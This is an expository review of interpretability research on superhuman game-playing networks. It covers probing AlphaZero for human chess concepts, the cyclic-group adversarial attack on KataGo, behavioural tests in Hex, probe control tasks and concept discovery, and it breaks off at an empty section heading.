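# Human concepts inside superhuman game-playing networks, and the gaps that adversaries find

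## The programs, the games and the two kinds of test

AlphaZero and KataGo are computer programs that play board games better than the best humans. AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) presented it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. KataGo plays only Go. Wu (2019) described it in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* and released its code. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, without using human games.

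Researchers have since examined such programs in two ways. Some look inside the program for concepts that human players use, such as whether one side can take the other's queen. Others train an opponent solely to beat the program, and then study how the program loses. The best-known search for human concepts examined AlphaZero in chess, and the best-known attack targeted KataGo in Go. The two programs share a design, but a result about AlphaZero's chess network is at best weak evidence about KataGo. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of AlphaZero's three games, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

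### How the programs choose a move

Each program combines a neural network with a search. The network passes a board position through a stack of layers, and the numbers that a layer produces are its activations. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a chess network with twenty blocks of layers, each ending in 16,384 activations. The last block feeds two output heads, a policy head that gives a probability for every possible next move and a value head that estimates how the game will end.

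The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position, walks down through positions already in the tree, and adds one new position at the end for the network to evaluate. At every fork on the way down, KataGo takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N(c)}$$

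Here $V(c)$ is the average value that the search has found below that move so far, $P(c)$ is the policy head's probability for the move, $N(c)$ is the number of earlier steps that went through it, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of $N(c)$ over all the moves at the fork. Suppose 100 steps have passed through a fork. One move has an average value of 0.5, a probability of 0.6 and 80 steps through it, so it scores about 0.58. Another has a value of 0.4, a probability of 0.1 and only 2 steps through it, so it scores about 0.77, and the next step goes there. The formula gives higher scores to moves that look good and to moves that the search has hardly tried. When the steps run out, the program generally plays the move that most of them went through.

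Different papers call these steps simulations, playouts or visits; "visits" is the usual word in work on KataGo. More visits mean stronger play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated that the strongest KataGo network of the time plays like a weak professional without search and overtakes the best humans at roughly 128 visits a move. At 512 visits, they estimated that it was more than 600 rating points above the top-ranked player. They chained together results between different programs to get these figures, assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin. The paper's main finding is a case where that assumption fails, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful, but the lead at 512 visits is large enough that KataGo would still be superhuman if they were off by a fair amount.

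The search relies on the network nearly all the time. The rules supply a result in place of the value head's estimate only when a line of play reaches the end of the game, and a game of Go can run to well over two hundred moves. A longer search will correct a mistaken estimate if it goes far enough to reach the consequences. Until then, the mistake affects which moves the search explores.

### How self-play trains the network

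Training starts from a network with random parameters. The program plays a game against itself, searching before each move. For each position it records how the search divided its visits among the available moves, written $\pi$, and how the game ended, written $z$ (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the quantity

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

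The first term grows as the value head's estimate $v$ gets further from the actual result. The second grows as the policy head's probabilities $p$ differ more from those the search produced, and the third keeps the parameters small. A search usually finds somewhat better moves than the policy head would alone. The policy head improves by imitating the search, and the next search starts from better move probabilities.

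This was enough for AlphaZero to beat Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. In a 100-game match with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Chess programs had become stronger than human champions long before, so beating Stockfish makes AlphaZero much stronger than any human player.

KataGo follows the same plan with some additions. Its network also predicts which player will own each point of the board at the end of the game. This helps locate misjudgements on the board during training, and Wu found that it speeds up learning. KataGo's first main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games, or about 500 GPU-days (days of work on a single graphics processor). The network that Wang and colleagues later attacked had over 15,000 GPU-days of training, so its weakness is hard to attribute to a lack of practice.

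It may have more to do with the content of the practice. Self-play trains a network on the positions that come up in its own games. Both programs add random noise to their move choices to widen the range of positions, but a shape that neither side has reason to build will still rarely come up, so training will do little to correct the network's errors about it.

### Groups, liberties and rings in Go

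The players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move after they are placed. Stones of one colour that connect along the grid lines, not diagonally, form a group. An empty intersection next to a group along a grid line is a liberty of that group. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, which removes the whole group from the board. Two passes in a row end the game. Under the scoring that KataGo mostly trained on, each player gets a point for every intersection they occupy or surround, and White gets a few extra points for moving second.

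A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with best play, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent cannot fill either one, because a stone placed there would have no liberties while the other eye stays open. A group without two eyes can still survive by linking up with a living group or by capturing some of the stones around it before its own liberties run out. In a race to capture, the group with more liberties usually wins, and if the counts are equal, whoever moves first has the advantage.

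A cyclic group is a set of connected stones that forms a loop around other stones. The diagram shows a small one at the left edge of a board. The vertical bars mark the edge, X is a black stone and O is a white one.

```
| O O O O O O .
| X X X X X O .
| X O O O X O .
| X O c O X a .
| X O O b X O .
| X X X X X O .
| O O O O O O .
```

Sixteen black stones form the ring. Seven white stones are inside it, and more white stones, which we assume are safe, surround it. A player finds the ring's liberties by going round it once and looking for empty points that touch it. There are two, a and b. The point c touches only white stones, so it is a liberty of the inner white group and does not help Black.

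The ring is dead, whoever moves first. If White starts, White plays a. Black can't save the ring by playing b, because that would fill its last liberty while the white stones inside still had a liberty at c. White then plays b and captures all sixteen stones. If Black starts at a, the ring gains a liberty at the next point to the right, but White plays there and leaves the ring with only b. If Black starts at b, White captures immediately by playing a.

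The same reasoning applies when the stones form a loop, because liberties are counted the same way for a ring as for a straight line. That is why an amateur can judge one. In real games the rings are larger, with more liberties to count and more nearby stones that either side might capture, so judging them can take some care, but weak players can still do it. One of the authors, a strong player, went through a game in which KataGo lost such a group, and Wang and colleagues report that even someone with a few months' experience might have found the moves to save it.

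The three layers of the diagram also match the stages of the attack on KataGo. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker first forms an inside group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then encircles KataGo's surrounding stones. Groups like this are very rare in ordinary play.

The input to KataGo's network marks the stones of any group that has exactly one, two or three liberties, so it would include the count for the ring in the diagram. The network has to work out the count itself when a ring has six or seven liberties.

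### Probes and adversaries

A probe tests whether a concept can be read from a network's activations. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, or a score for how freely the pieces can move. They compute the concept for a large set of positions, run the same positions through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weighted sum of those activations to predict the concept, and this fitted model is the probe. If it also predicts well on positions not used in the fitting, the concept is decodable from that layer. The network itself may never compute anything like the probe, and McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures a correlation between concept and activations and does not establish causes.

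An adversarial policy shows where a program plays badly. Wang and colleagues trained one on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, the victim. The adversary makes only legal moves. During training it can query the victim's network on any position, but it has no access to the network's parameters. The trained adversary beats KataGo at superhuman settings in more than 97% of games, yet it loses to amateurs whom KataGo beats. This is good evidence that the adversary exploits one particular weakness and does not play Go well in general.

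If an adversary wins regularly, the victim has a weakness. If it fails to win, the victim may still have one, since a longer training run or a different method might succeed. The game results also don't show what went wrong inside the network. The probes examine AlphaZero's network without its search, while the adversary has to defeat KataGo's network and search together.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

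The claim that AlphaZero understands chess, or that KataGo understands Go, could mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as proof of another.

Calling a program superhuman could mean that it wins ordinary games, which match results establish. But both sides in an ordinary game are trying to play well, so a match record is an average over the positions that such games produce.

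It could mean that a concept is decodable. A successful probe establishes this for positions like those in its test set, which McGrath and colleagues drew from an archive of human games. A good probe can show that the network has put a fact about the position into a form that a simple formula can extract. It cannot show that the network has added information, because every fact about the position is already in the input.

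A stronger claim is that the program uses the concept when it chooses moves. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played does so because its programmers wrote human concepts such as king safety and mobility into its evaluation formula. Nobody wrote these concepts into AlphaZero, and its activations could carry information about king safety that neither the policy head nor the value head uses. To test whether AlphaZero uses this information, researchers can alter it inside the network and see whether the moves change.

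The strongest claim is that the program judges the concept correctly in every position. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions. No sample of typical ones can establish the claim, but a single clear counterexample refutes it. A program could represent liberties, rely on them in every capture it makes, get them right in ten thousand ordinary games, and still misjudge ring-shaped groups.

Here, "robust understanding" refers to this demanding end, where a program judges a concept correctly wherever it applies, including in rare positions that an opponent has chosen because the program handles them badly. The question is whether superhuman results and decodable concepts together are good evidence of such understanding.

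## How AlphaZero was probed for human chess concepts

Researchers had already found human concepts inside networks that classify images or model language, but people had supplied the training data for those networks, and often the concepts themselves as labels. AlphaZero was a cleaner test because it trained only on its own games. McGrath and colleagues, including Vladimir Kramnik, the world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, released their study in 2021 and published a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2022. They trained AlphaZero's chess network from scratch for a million steps, using 4,096 positions to adjust the parameters at each step. They then examined copies of the network saved at different points to find out when in training a concept becomes decodable, as well as at which layer.

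### The concepts and the positions

Nobody can label hundreds of thousands of positions by hand, so every concept had to be something a computer could calculate. McGrath and colleagues took 93 of their concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, which scores a position by adding up terms for material (the pieces each side has left), mobility, king safety, threats, space and other things that human players care about. The total score and the separate terms all served as concepts. The team wrote another 116 functions themselves. Some of these test simple conditions, such as whether the player to move is in check, can take the opponent's queen, or has a pawn pinned to the king (one that shields the king from an attacking piece).

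In these probes, "king safety" means the number that Stockfish's programmers chose to calculate, which only approximates what a grandmaster means by the phrase. If a probe can't predict that number, the network may lack the concept, or it may have a better version of it.

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. After removing duplicates, the team drew 100,000 positions for fitting the probes, 30,000 for tuning them and 30,000 for testing them. This averages fewer than two positions per game, so the test set should contain few near-copies of positions used for fitting. For yes-or-no concepts, the team used equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some concepts are uncommon even in 100,000 games, and balancing left 50,363 positions for fitting the rarest.

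### From a position to a score

The 16,384 activations at the end of each block amount to 256 numbers for every square of the board. A block adds its own output to the numbers it receives:

$$z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$$

Here $z_d$ denotes the activations at layer $d$, $z_0$ is the input, and $f_d$ is the next block's calculation. Information therefore carries forward unless a later block cancels it.

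McGrath and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each concept, at each layer, in each copy of the network they examined. The network itself stayed fixed. For a concept with a range of values, such as mobility, the probe's weighted sum includes a constant $b$:

$$g(z_d) = w^{\top} z_d + b$$

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe turns the same sum into a probability:

$$g(z_d) = \sigma(w^{\top} z_d + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

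The fitting procedure looks for the weights $w$ that make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$L\big(g(z_d),\,c(z_0)\big) + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first part measures how far the probe's predictions are from the concept's true values $c(z_0)$ over the training positions. The second part, called an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute values of the weights. Without it, a probe with 16,384 weights and 100,000 examples could fit chance patterns in its training set. The penalty tends to push the weights of unhelpful activations to exactly zero, so the probe relies on relatively few activations. The team set the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, by cross-validation: they tried several values and kept the one that predicted best on positions left out of the fitting.

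The concept might be "the player to move can capture the opponent's queen", and the position one where it is White's turn and a white knight attacks Black's queen. The concept function finds the capture among White's legal moves and returns 1. The researchers run the position through the network and record the activations at one layer, for example layer 10. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. If the total is 1.4, the probability is $\sigma(1.4)$, or about 0.80. This is above one half, so the probe correctly predicts "yes".

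Now suppose the probe is correct on 90% of the test positions. Half of the test positions have a capturable queen, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time. McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect probe scores 1. An accuracy of 90% becomes (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8.

For concepts with a range of values, the score is the coefficient of determination:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - g)^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

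The denominator is the total squared error from always guessing the concept's average value $\bar{c}$. An $r^2$ of 0.75 means the probe's total squared error is a quarter of that, so its typical error is still about half the concept's standard deviation.

A probe could score well for reasons unrelated to what AlphaZero learned, so the study used three controls. First, the team probed the raw input to see how much a weighted sum can extract without any network. Second, they probed the network before training, when its parameters were random, because merely mixing the input into a larger set of numbers can make some concepts easier to extract. Third, they replaced the concept with random labels, and the probes scored zero at every layer and every stage of training. No property of a position can predict a random label, so a score above zero would have suggested a leak between the training and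 test sets. For many of the real concepts, the first two controls gave low scores, so the higher scores in the trained network must come from training.

### What became decodable, and when

McGrath and colleagues plotted each concept's score against both training time and depth, and called the results what-when-where plots. By 64,000 training steps, the probes for Stockfish's total score reached an $r^2$ above 0.75 from layer 10 onwards. Many other concepts follow a similar pattern, with low scores at every layer until about 32,000 steps, 3% of the way through training. In later training, their scores rise steeply across the first layers and level off by about layer 10. The team concluded that the second half of the network is either choosing moves or computing things that none of their concepts describe.

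The bishop pair, which a player has while both of their bishops are still on the board, shows up later than most concepts. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), which summarises these plots, it is clearest very late in training and in the middle to late layers.

Mate threats are another exception to the levelling off. The concept is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move, so computing it requires looking a move ahead. Its score keeps rising throughout the network, which McGrath and colleagues take as evidence that the network does some one-step planning before any search begins.

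Some concepts become harder to decode later in training or deeper in the network. Stockfish's term for threats first becomes easier to decode as AlphaZero improves, then harder. The material score becomes harder to predict from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. The probes could decode imbalance, a Stockfish term that adjusts the material count for combinations of pieces that work well together, from early layers but not at all from the last layer.

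AlphaZero may still take threats into account even when the probe for them scores low. The probe's target is a formula written by the programmers of a weaker engine, and a network that evaluates threats better than the formula will differ from it more often. The network may also compute a quantity early, use it, and no longer need it by the time it picks a move. And a linear probe can only find information that a weighted sum can extract, so a low score doesn't establish that the information is gone.

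These patterns might have arisen by chance in one training run, so McGrath and colleagues also probed a second network, trained from different random parameters, and published its plots. Separate runs differ a lot in how they play. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. In two of four training runs, the policy head gave about 90% of its probability to one reply, and in the other two it gave almost as much to the other.

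### Twelve errors and a capturable queen

A probe's score averages over thousands of positions, which can hide patterns in its largest errors. McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at its most accurate, at layer 10 after a million training steps, and examined the test positions with the top 0.05% of squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

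McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe to AlphaZero's activations to reproduce Stockfish's evaluation, but its predictions were wrong in positions where a queen was being exchanged. Suppose Black's queen has just captured White's queen and White is about to recapture. Stockfish's evaluation function counts the pieces on the board and finds White a queen down, which would normally be a lost position, even though the material will be level again one move later. This error does little harm in Stockfish because other code extends the search until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search has no such rule and may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network needs to account for the recapture. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the probe failed to match Stockfish's number because the activations already reflected the coming recapture.

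If they are right, the largest errors in that direction come from the target, and the network's evaluation is more accurate. In that case, $r^2$ can understate what the network has learned, because it counts every such position against the probe.

Another possible explanation is that the probe simply handles very large deficits badly. Strong players usually resign when they lose a queen for nothing, so most archive positions where White is a queen down are probably in the middle of an exchange, and such a probe would make the same 12 errors. Testing the probe on positions where the queen is gone for good would help separate the two explanations. The mate-threat result does give some independent support to the idea that the network looks ahead.

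### Human concepts and the value head

The probes predict human concepts from activations. McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction and tried to predict the value head's output from human concepts. Their model was

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(w^{\top} c + b)$$

where $c$ is a list of concept values for the position and the function $\tanh$ squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as the value head's. If a concept gets a large weight, it helps to predict AlphaZero's opinion of the position.

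They began with a list of five numbers: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move has than the opponent. Each number has a weight, and dividing that weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. After about 128,000 steps, these values had settled near the ones beginners learn, which are roughly 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

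They then used six broader Stockfish terms. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility were not until after 8,000 steps, and they grew substantially only from 32,000 on, about when the probe scores for these concepts also jumped. Imbalance received a small weight at 32,000 steps that soon fell to almost zero, which is consistent with the failure to decode imbalance from the last layer. The weights are averages over three training runs, so the order in which the concepts appear is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

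Kramnik reached a similar conclusion before he had seen any of these results, by studying matches between copies of AlphaZero from different points in training. The copy from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, and Kramnik thought the earlier copy had only a crude grasp of material. The copy from 64,000 steps beat the one from 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws, which he put down mainly to a better understanding of king safety in unbalanced positions. This is one expert's reading of a few hundred games, but it puts material before king safety, as the regression does.

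Both kinds of regression can only find what is on the researchers' list. To look for structure without a list, the team used non-negative matrix factorisation. This method takes a large table of activations $Z$ and approximates it as the product of two much smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$Z \approx \Omega F$$

Each row of $F$ is a recurring pattern of activations, and $\Omega$ records where each pattern occurs and how strongly. A person then looks at the places where a pattern is strong and tries to identify what they have in common. The team recognised several patterns this way, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. Those are also the layers where the probes' predictions of human concepts had stopped improving.

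### What a high score leaves open

McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their regression on the value head, like their probes, shows only correlations, so a concept that predicts AlphaZero's evaluation may not be one of its causes.

Confounders, properties that tend to accompany the one under study, make this worse. A player with more pieces usually has more moves available, so a probe for mobility could score fairly well by detecting material instead. The raw-input control reveals this only if the confounder is easy to extract from the board. If AlphaZero learned to compute an intermediate quantity that correlates with mobility, the probe's score would rise with training and depth just as it would if the network represented mobility.

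The method also sets no threshold at which a concept counts as present. An $r^2$ of 0.75 could mean that AlphaZero has the concept, half of it, or a related one. The score also depends on the kind of probe. A more flexible probe would find more, but it might compute part of the concept itself. With enough flexibility, it could compute the whole concept from the raw board, and we would learn little about AlphaZero from the result.

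### Later decoding in chess networks

The unexplained later layers were the starting point for Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, who searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans don't have. They too treat a concept as a direction $v$ in the space of activations, but they find it without human labels. For a given position they take the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and compare it with lines that it rated worse. They then look for the sparsest $v$ that satisfies

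$$v^{\top} z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top} z_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ those along a worse one. A direction like this may stand for something that the preferred plan increases, such as the activity of a piece. Reversing the inequality finds things that the plan avoids.

To decide where to look, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from grandmaster games. At layer 19, the last before the output heads in their numbering, the activations from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those from human games in 7,857. The raw inputs did not show this gap of about 5%. The result suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games don't, but it doesn't identify it.

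Schut and colleagues kept only the candidate directions that could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero to choose better moves, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's games could.

Schut and colleagues then tested some of the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. In total, they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. All four improved, by between one and five puzzles. There was no comparison group, and the players may simply have learned to expect strange-looking moves. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, which seems right. Even so,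 a list of human concepts probably leaves out part of what AlphaZero's network represents.

Human concepts also fade with depth in a different kind of chess network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search and did not learn by self-play. The study used expert-labelled positions to test for six strategic concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). In the early layers, the best probes reached up to about 85% accuracy, which would be 0.7 on McGrath and colleagues' scale if the classes were balanced. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65%. In AlphaZero, many concepts level off instead of declining this sharply.

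Lomasov and colleagues also tested their probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. They report that accuracy fell by 10–20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. Their table shows smaller drops, from about 1 to 12 percentage points depending on the concept and the type of probe. They fitted the probes on standard chess and had only 40 Chess960 positions per concept. A probe can fail on unfamiliar positions because the network represents the concept badly there, or because it represents the concept slightly differently and the probe's weights no longer match. The experiment is a reason for caution about using a probe outside the positions it was fitted on, but it doesn't show that the network only memorised.

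Leela Chess Zero is the actively developed program most similar to AlphaZero. It is open-source and learns from self-play with the same kind of search, and its recent networks are transformers. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of such a network with sparse substitutes that reproduce most of its computation and are easier to inspect. In a detailed case study, they could follow tactical considerations through the network and check them against the position. This is much more detailed than a probe score, but a case study doesn't show how common such readable pathways are.

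Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the clearest gap so far between what a chess network represents and what it plays. They fed Leela's activations from each layer directly to the policy head, skipping the later layers, to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In thousands of puzzles with one clearly winning line, an intermediate layer produced the right move but the final output did not. Some of these puzzles were checkmates in two moves.

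Sandmann and colleagues selected 8,648 of these forgotten puzzles and probed the network for the later moves of the winning line. The probes could still decode these moves, much as they can in puzzles that Leela solves. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy head's top move. Most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers altered the activations to weaken the network's bias toward safe play, it found the solution in 71.7% of cases.

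These results apply to the network without its search, and a search may well find a checkmate that the policy head passes over. But Leela is an AlphaZero-style network, and in these positions a probe would indicate that the network represents a winning line that its policy head then rejects. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, had already combined probes with behavioural tests to see whether the program acts on the concepts it represents.

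## Tests that go beyond decoding a concept

In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network represented a winning line but played a different move. A concept can also be decoded from a network even if the network doesn't use it. Suppose a toy network's last layer has only two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, where $z_1$ equals a score for king safety and the network's estimate of the game's result is $\tanh(z_2)$. A probe can decode king safety perfectly from $z_1$, but the estimate depends only on $z_2$.

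In ordinary games, the player with the safer king is often winning, so the two activations tend to rise and fall together. A regression that predicts the estimate from king safety would therefore also do well. McGrath and colleagues used both methods on AlphaZero, and both would give a positive result even for a network that ignores king safety.

Real networks could easily end up like this, because information carries forward from block to block whether or not a later layer needs it. A network may also produce one quantity as a by-product of computing another. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing in language research, describes a test by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who built datasets in which a linguistic property doesn't help with the network's task. If a probe can still decode the property from a network trained on such data, the probe's score is not evidence that the network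 relies on it.

### Control tasks

A good score may also come from a flexible probe that computes part of the concept itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe learns in this way by training the same kinds of probe on a second, meaningless task. The real task was to predict, from the activations of the language model ELMo, which of 45 grammatical labels, such as noun or verb, applies to each word in a sentence. For the control task, every word in the vocabulary was given one of the 45 labels at random. A word keeps its random label wherever it appears, so a probe can memorise the labels, but there is no reason to expect ELMo to represent them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

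A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe can learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units barely changed accuracy on the real task, at 97.2%, and raised selectivity to 16.6.

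Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one seems to hold a concept. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may score higher because word identity is easier to decode there. The plots of AlphaZero's concepts also compare layers by raw score, so they could be distorted in a similar way, though probably less, since the probes were linear and had a penalty on their weights.

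McGrath and colleagues did try random labels, but their control tests something different. A probe that memorises a random label for "love" can reuse it in the test set, because words recur in new sentences. The chess positions in the test set are new, so memorising random labels for the training positions doesn't help, however flexible the probe is. Their score of zero therefore doesn't measure how much of a concept the probe could have learned by itself.

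*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best possible probe just memorises a list. The paper proposes a different baseline, called a control function. According to *Probing Classifiers*, later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and practice, so the choice between them probably matters less than having some baseline of this kind.

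### Changing the activations

A highly selective probe could still be reading $z_1$ in the toy network. To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers can intervene by altering its activations. If $v$ is the direction along which a probe reads the concept, they can strengthen the concept or remove it:

$$z' = z + \alpha v \qquad \text{or} \qquad z' = z - \frac{v^{\top}z}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

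The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. After the removal, the probe gives the same reading for every position. In the toy network, neither change would affect the estimate, so we would learn that the network ignores king safety.

In a real network, the result of removing a concept can mislead in two ways. If play stays the same, the network may hold the same information along another direction that the probe missed. If play gets worse, the cause may be general damage, since a large change can produce activations that never occur in a real game. Researchers can check for this by testing whether a change of the same size in a random direction does as much harm.

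Some work on chess networks includes interventions. In the 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues amplified a concept direction in AlphaZero and observed the effect on play. Another intervention weakened Leela's bias toward safe play. These experiments can support a causal claim about the particular directions the researchers changed.

### Hex: probes and forced moves

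Researchers can also, without changing the network, set up positions where only a player who acts on the concept will win. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this with a Hex agent in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* and also probed the agent for the same concepts.

Hex players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. The game has no captures or ties. The agent was an AlphaZero-style program for a 9×9 board, with an eight-layer network and a search tree of 64 positions per move. Playing Black, it won 92% of its games against MoHex, an established Hex program.

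The team took nine concepts from books on Hex strategy. One is the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the owner fills the other and connects the pieces. Most of the nine are patterns like this that guarantee or help a connection. Two, the dead cell and the captured cell, are about where not to play. A dead cell can't affect the outcome, whichever player fills it, and a captured cell is one that a player can make dead.

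Lovering and colleagues generated boards with and without each concept and fitted linear probes to the agent's activations. They adapted Hewitt and Liang's control by shuffling the cells' contents in the same random way on every board. The rearranged boards contain as much information as the originals but no meaningful Hex patterns. The probes did much better on the real boards, so the network had learned something about the patterns themselves.

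Probes decoded different concepts best at different depths. Some patterns are already linked to the player's edges, so using them correctly wins the game, and probes decoded these best from the final layers. The middle layers were best for decoding patterns that help only later in the game.

To build a behavioural test, the researchers put a pattern at a random place on the board, connected both players' pieces to their edges, and added other pieces until the position was legal. If White attacks the pattern, Black loses unless it plays one particular reply. An agent that regularly finds this reply on many such boards is playing as if it has the concept. For dead and captured cells, the researchers let the agent continue the game against itself and checked whether it filled any of them.

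By the end of training, the agent did well on both the probes and the behavioural tests of connecting patterns. Scores on the behavioural tests began to rise about halfway through training, first for the agent with its search and then for the policy head alone. The probes improved after that, so the agent was making the right moves before the concepts were easy to decode.

This is the reverse of the Leela result, because the search can find the winning reply to an attack on a bridge by trying moves, without any general idea of a bridge. The policy head then learns to imitate the search, and the network comes to represent the pattern. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers the concepts before the network represents them. Two ladder concepts, which concern chases along the edge, were exceptions. Probes could decode them easily, perhaps because they come in fewer forms.

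The agent even began to improve on the behavioural tests before its network had learned which cells touch. The researchers looked for the pairs of cells to which the first layer assigns the most similar numbers. These pairs began to match real neighbours only after the first gains on the tests, and nearly matched the whole board by the fifteenth of twenty saved copies. So a correct move in a forced position is weak evidence of what the network has learned unless the policy head also finds it without a search.

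The agent did less well on the tests of dead and captured cells. At the end of training, it still wasted a move in about 25% of these tests. A high probe score for these cells could not have revealed this, because it would show only that the network can identify them.

Even so, the agent may encode that a move is useless and still play it, because its training rewards winning but not winning quickly. In one game analysed by hand, the agent preferred a move that prolonged the game to one that won immediately, and assigned both a value above 0.98. The tests of connecting patterns avoid this ambiguity because a wrong move loses the game. A fairer test of dead cells would use positions where wasting a move also loses the game.

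### What only the machine knows

Probes and behavioural tests in this style begin with a concept that people already have, so they leave out what only the machine knows. In the published version of their study, Schut and colleagues write $H$ for what humans know and $M$ for what the machine knows. The shared knowledge is $M \cap H$, while $M - H$ is known only to the machine and $H - M$ only to humans. The researchers argue that most interpretability research looks only at $M \cap H$. They wanted to search $M - H$, and their example of what it contains is move 37 from the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program. The move was very strong, and it surprised both Lee and the commentators.

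Their method looks for a vector $v$ in AlphaZero's activations that solves this problem:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that } v \text{ satisfies the concept's constraints}$$

Like the probes' L1 penalty, $\lVert v \rVert_1$ is a sum of absolute values, so the concept depends on few activations. The problem is convex, so any solution with no better one nearby is the best overall, and standard software can find it.

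The constraints depend on the kind of concept. A static concept is present in a single position, and a researcher with labelled examples can require $v^{\top}z \ge 0$ for each position that contains it. Schut and colleagues used static concepts only to check the method on concepts they already knew.

The new concepts are all dynamic, meaning they show up over a sequence of moves and could explain a plan. Their constraints are the comparisons described earlier between AlphaZero's preferred line and worse ones.

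The worse lines branch from the preferred one at several moves. This adds constraints, which makes it less likely that $v$ reflects noise or mixes several ideas. The researchers skipped pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, because AlphaZero's choice between them may be arbitrary. The all-zero vector would satisfy every constraint as written, so in practice the method has to require some minimum difference.

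To focus on what AlphaZero learned late, the researchers took positions from its games where two versions 75 rating points apart disagreed about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker, so both were already very good.

### Teaching the concept to a network

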